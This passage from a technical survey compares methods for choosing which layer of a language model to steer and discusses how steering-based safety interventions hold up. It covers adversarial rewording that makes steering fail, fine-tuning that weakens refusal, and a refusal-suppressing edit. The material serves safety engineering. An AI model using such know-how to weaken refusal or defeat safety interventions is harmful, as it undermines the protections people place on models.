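LayerNavigator would choose layer A and TopoSteer would choose layer B. TopoSteer first rescales the states at each layer, which narrows the gap here but doesn't change the order. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with the rescaling held fixed, more variation between pairs always raises their score and lowers discriminability.

The comparison covered five models, with steering at one, two or three layers. TopoSteer did better than LayerNavigator in 7 of the 15 comparisons and worse in 7. A variant that first scales every difference to length 1 did better in 10 and worse in 4. This casts some doubt on the paper's explanation of why TopoSteer works, which is that LayerNavigator's consistency score misses something important by ignoring the lengths of the differences. The more successful variant ignores them too. W2S-Multi, which does test candidate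 layers, averaged 81.3 percent on the same tasks, against 78.9 percent for TopoSteer, and took about twice as long.

Robertson and colleagues narrow the search by testing only the 15 layers with the highest directional alignment, which is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of differences at the last token of the prompt. This reduced the average number of trials needed to get within 5 percent of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2, but it made the result noticeably worse for 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept.

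Directional alignment and the TopoSteer variant are nearly opposites. If all the differences point the same way, alignment has its highest value, 1, and the variant has its lowest, 0. Yet each helped find good layers in its own experiments. These used different models and tests, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that at least one score works because it happens to be high at the best layers on those tests, not for its stated reason.

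*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) has a clearer rationale for its score, which is how often the logit lens ranks the right token first at a given layer. The logit lens uses the model's output matrix. Steering towards a word should work if that matrix turns the steering vector into support for the word, and a high score suggests that the layer represents the answer in a form the matrix can use. On tasks with one-token answers, the correlation between the score and the steering effect across layers was between 0.63 and 0.92.

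In the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, steering on these tasks worked well only near the end and did almost nothing at the middle layer. A trained probe distinguished the target answer from others with over 93 percent accuracy at every layer, so its accuracy was little help in choosing where to steer.

Billa's correlation between the score and the steering effect comes partly from depth, since both tend to rise towards the end of the network. After Billa controlled for depth, the correlation was 0.51. But always choosing the second-to-last layer worked just as well as choosing by score on three of the five tasks, and only somewhat worse on the other two. Billa also had to exclude the last layer by hand, because on geography questions it had the highest score but steering there had almost no effect.

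None of these four methods relies on a claim about stages, so their success isn't evidence for or against stages.

### When a missing explanation matters

A prediction without an explanation can fail when something it doesn't account for changes. LayerNavigator, TopoSteer and directional alignment use only the states at the layer they score, and those states don't depend on later layers. Retraining only the last 12 layers of a 32-layer model would leave all three scores at layer 13 unchanged. But it could greatly change the effect of steering there, because the later layers determine how much of the disturbance reaches the output. Billa's score includes the output matrix but not the layers in between.

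Knowing how an intervention works can help an engineer anticipate such failures. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* found that vectors learned at different layers gave similar improvements, and it examined how two of them worked in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector at the last layer worked largely by making the model start its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. The vector one layer earlier worked partly through the last layer's MLP. From the curve alone, an engineer would know only that both layers work. An engineer who also knew how the last-layer vector works could predict that it will probably lose most of its value if the prompt already determines the first word of the answer.

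### Rewording and further training

Rewording the examples can make a layer score inaccurate. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, replaced words with synonyms or changed their spelling, searching for changes that kept the meaning but made steering fail. For three behaviours in Qwen3-14B, with steering vectors made from average differences, LayerNavigator's choice was one or two layers away from the best one before the rewording and 9 to 17 layers away after it. In a larger Qwen3 model, its choice sometimes moved closer to the best layer. Ordinary rewording would probably do less harm, because it isn't chosen to make steering fail.

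Le and Le then made new steering vectors from the reworded examples, which they call adversarial training, although the model's weights stay the same. In medium-sized and large models, two of the four methods for making vectors produced new ones that partly restored steering on reworded questions. The best layer also changed, but LayerNavigator, the only selection method they tested, often failed to find it, so an engineer who relied on its choice would have missed part of the improvement.

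Further training can also make the layer picked before it a poor choice. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on medical data. Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data are harmless. To restore refusal, they strengthened a refusal direction in the weights of one layer, then measured how often an automated attack still succeeded.

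| Refusal direction taken from | Layer changed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | None | 31% |
| Original model | Best layer in the original model | 20% |
| Original model | Best layer in the medical model | 4% |
| Medical model | Best layer in the medical model | 25% |

The original direction still worked, but it worked best at the new layer. On this attack, Chhabra and colleagues would have lost most of the benefit by keeping the old layer. However, this is a single comparison on one model, and on three other safety measures the two layers differed by at most one percentage point.

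An intervention can also lose most of its effect even though later training barely changes the edit. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built steering into the weights of five models and then trained the models further. An edit that suppressed refusal lost 69 percent of its effect on average after training on example answers, and 2 percent after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training reversed only about 0.4 percent of the edit, so most of the lost effect must come from other changes in the network. Glass and colleagues recommend testing built-in steering again after any further training.

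Transfer between related models is similarly uneven. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* also trained vectors for all layers together and moved them between models of the same family. Vectors from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74 percent of the gain it got from its own vectors. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B worse. These results show that an intervention can fail to transfer even between models with the same architecture, though they don't isolate the choice of layer.

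### Retesting safety interventions

Engineers who use a curve to choose a layer for a safety intervention should retest that layer whenever the model, the behaviour or the training changes. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that protecting the layers indicated by a patching curve did not reliably preserve refusal under harmful fine-tuning. They also found that the depth at which refusal could be recovered in Llama 3.1 8B moved from layer 15 to layers 27–28.

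The test should also resemble the way people will use the model. When *How Far Can You Steer?* applied its chosen settings to written replies, steering changed sycophancy in both directions as intended. Steering towards refusal failed, and the average refusal score fell from 2.62 to 2.51 on a scale from 0 to 4. The study didn't repeat the layer sweep on written replies, so it's unclear whether another layer would have worked better.

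Side effects are another reason to compare layers again. The same study chose each layer only by its effect on the behaviour, then adjusted the steering strength to limit damage to other abilities. Accuracy on school mathematics problems, which it hadn't used to set that limit, fell by 10 percentage points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 settings. A layer with a slightly smaller effect on the behaviour might do less damage, so engineers should measure both at each candidate layer. The candidates should include layers far from the old choice, since the best layer can move by ten or more.
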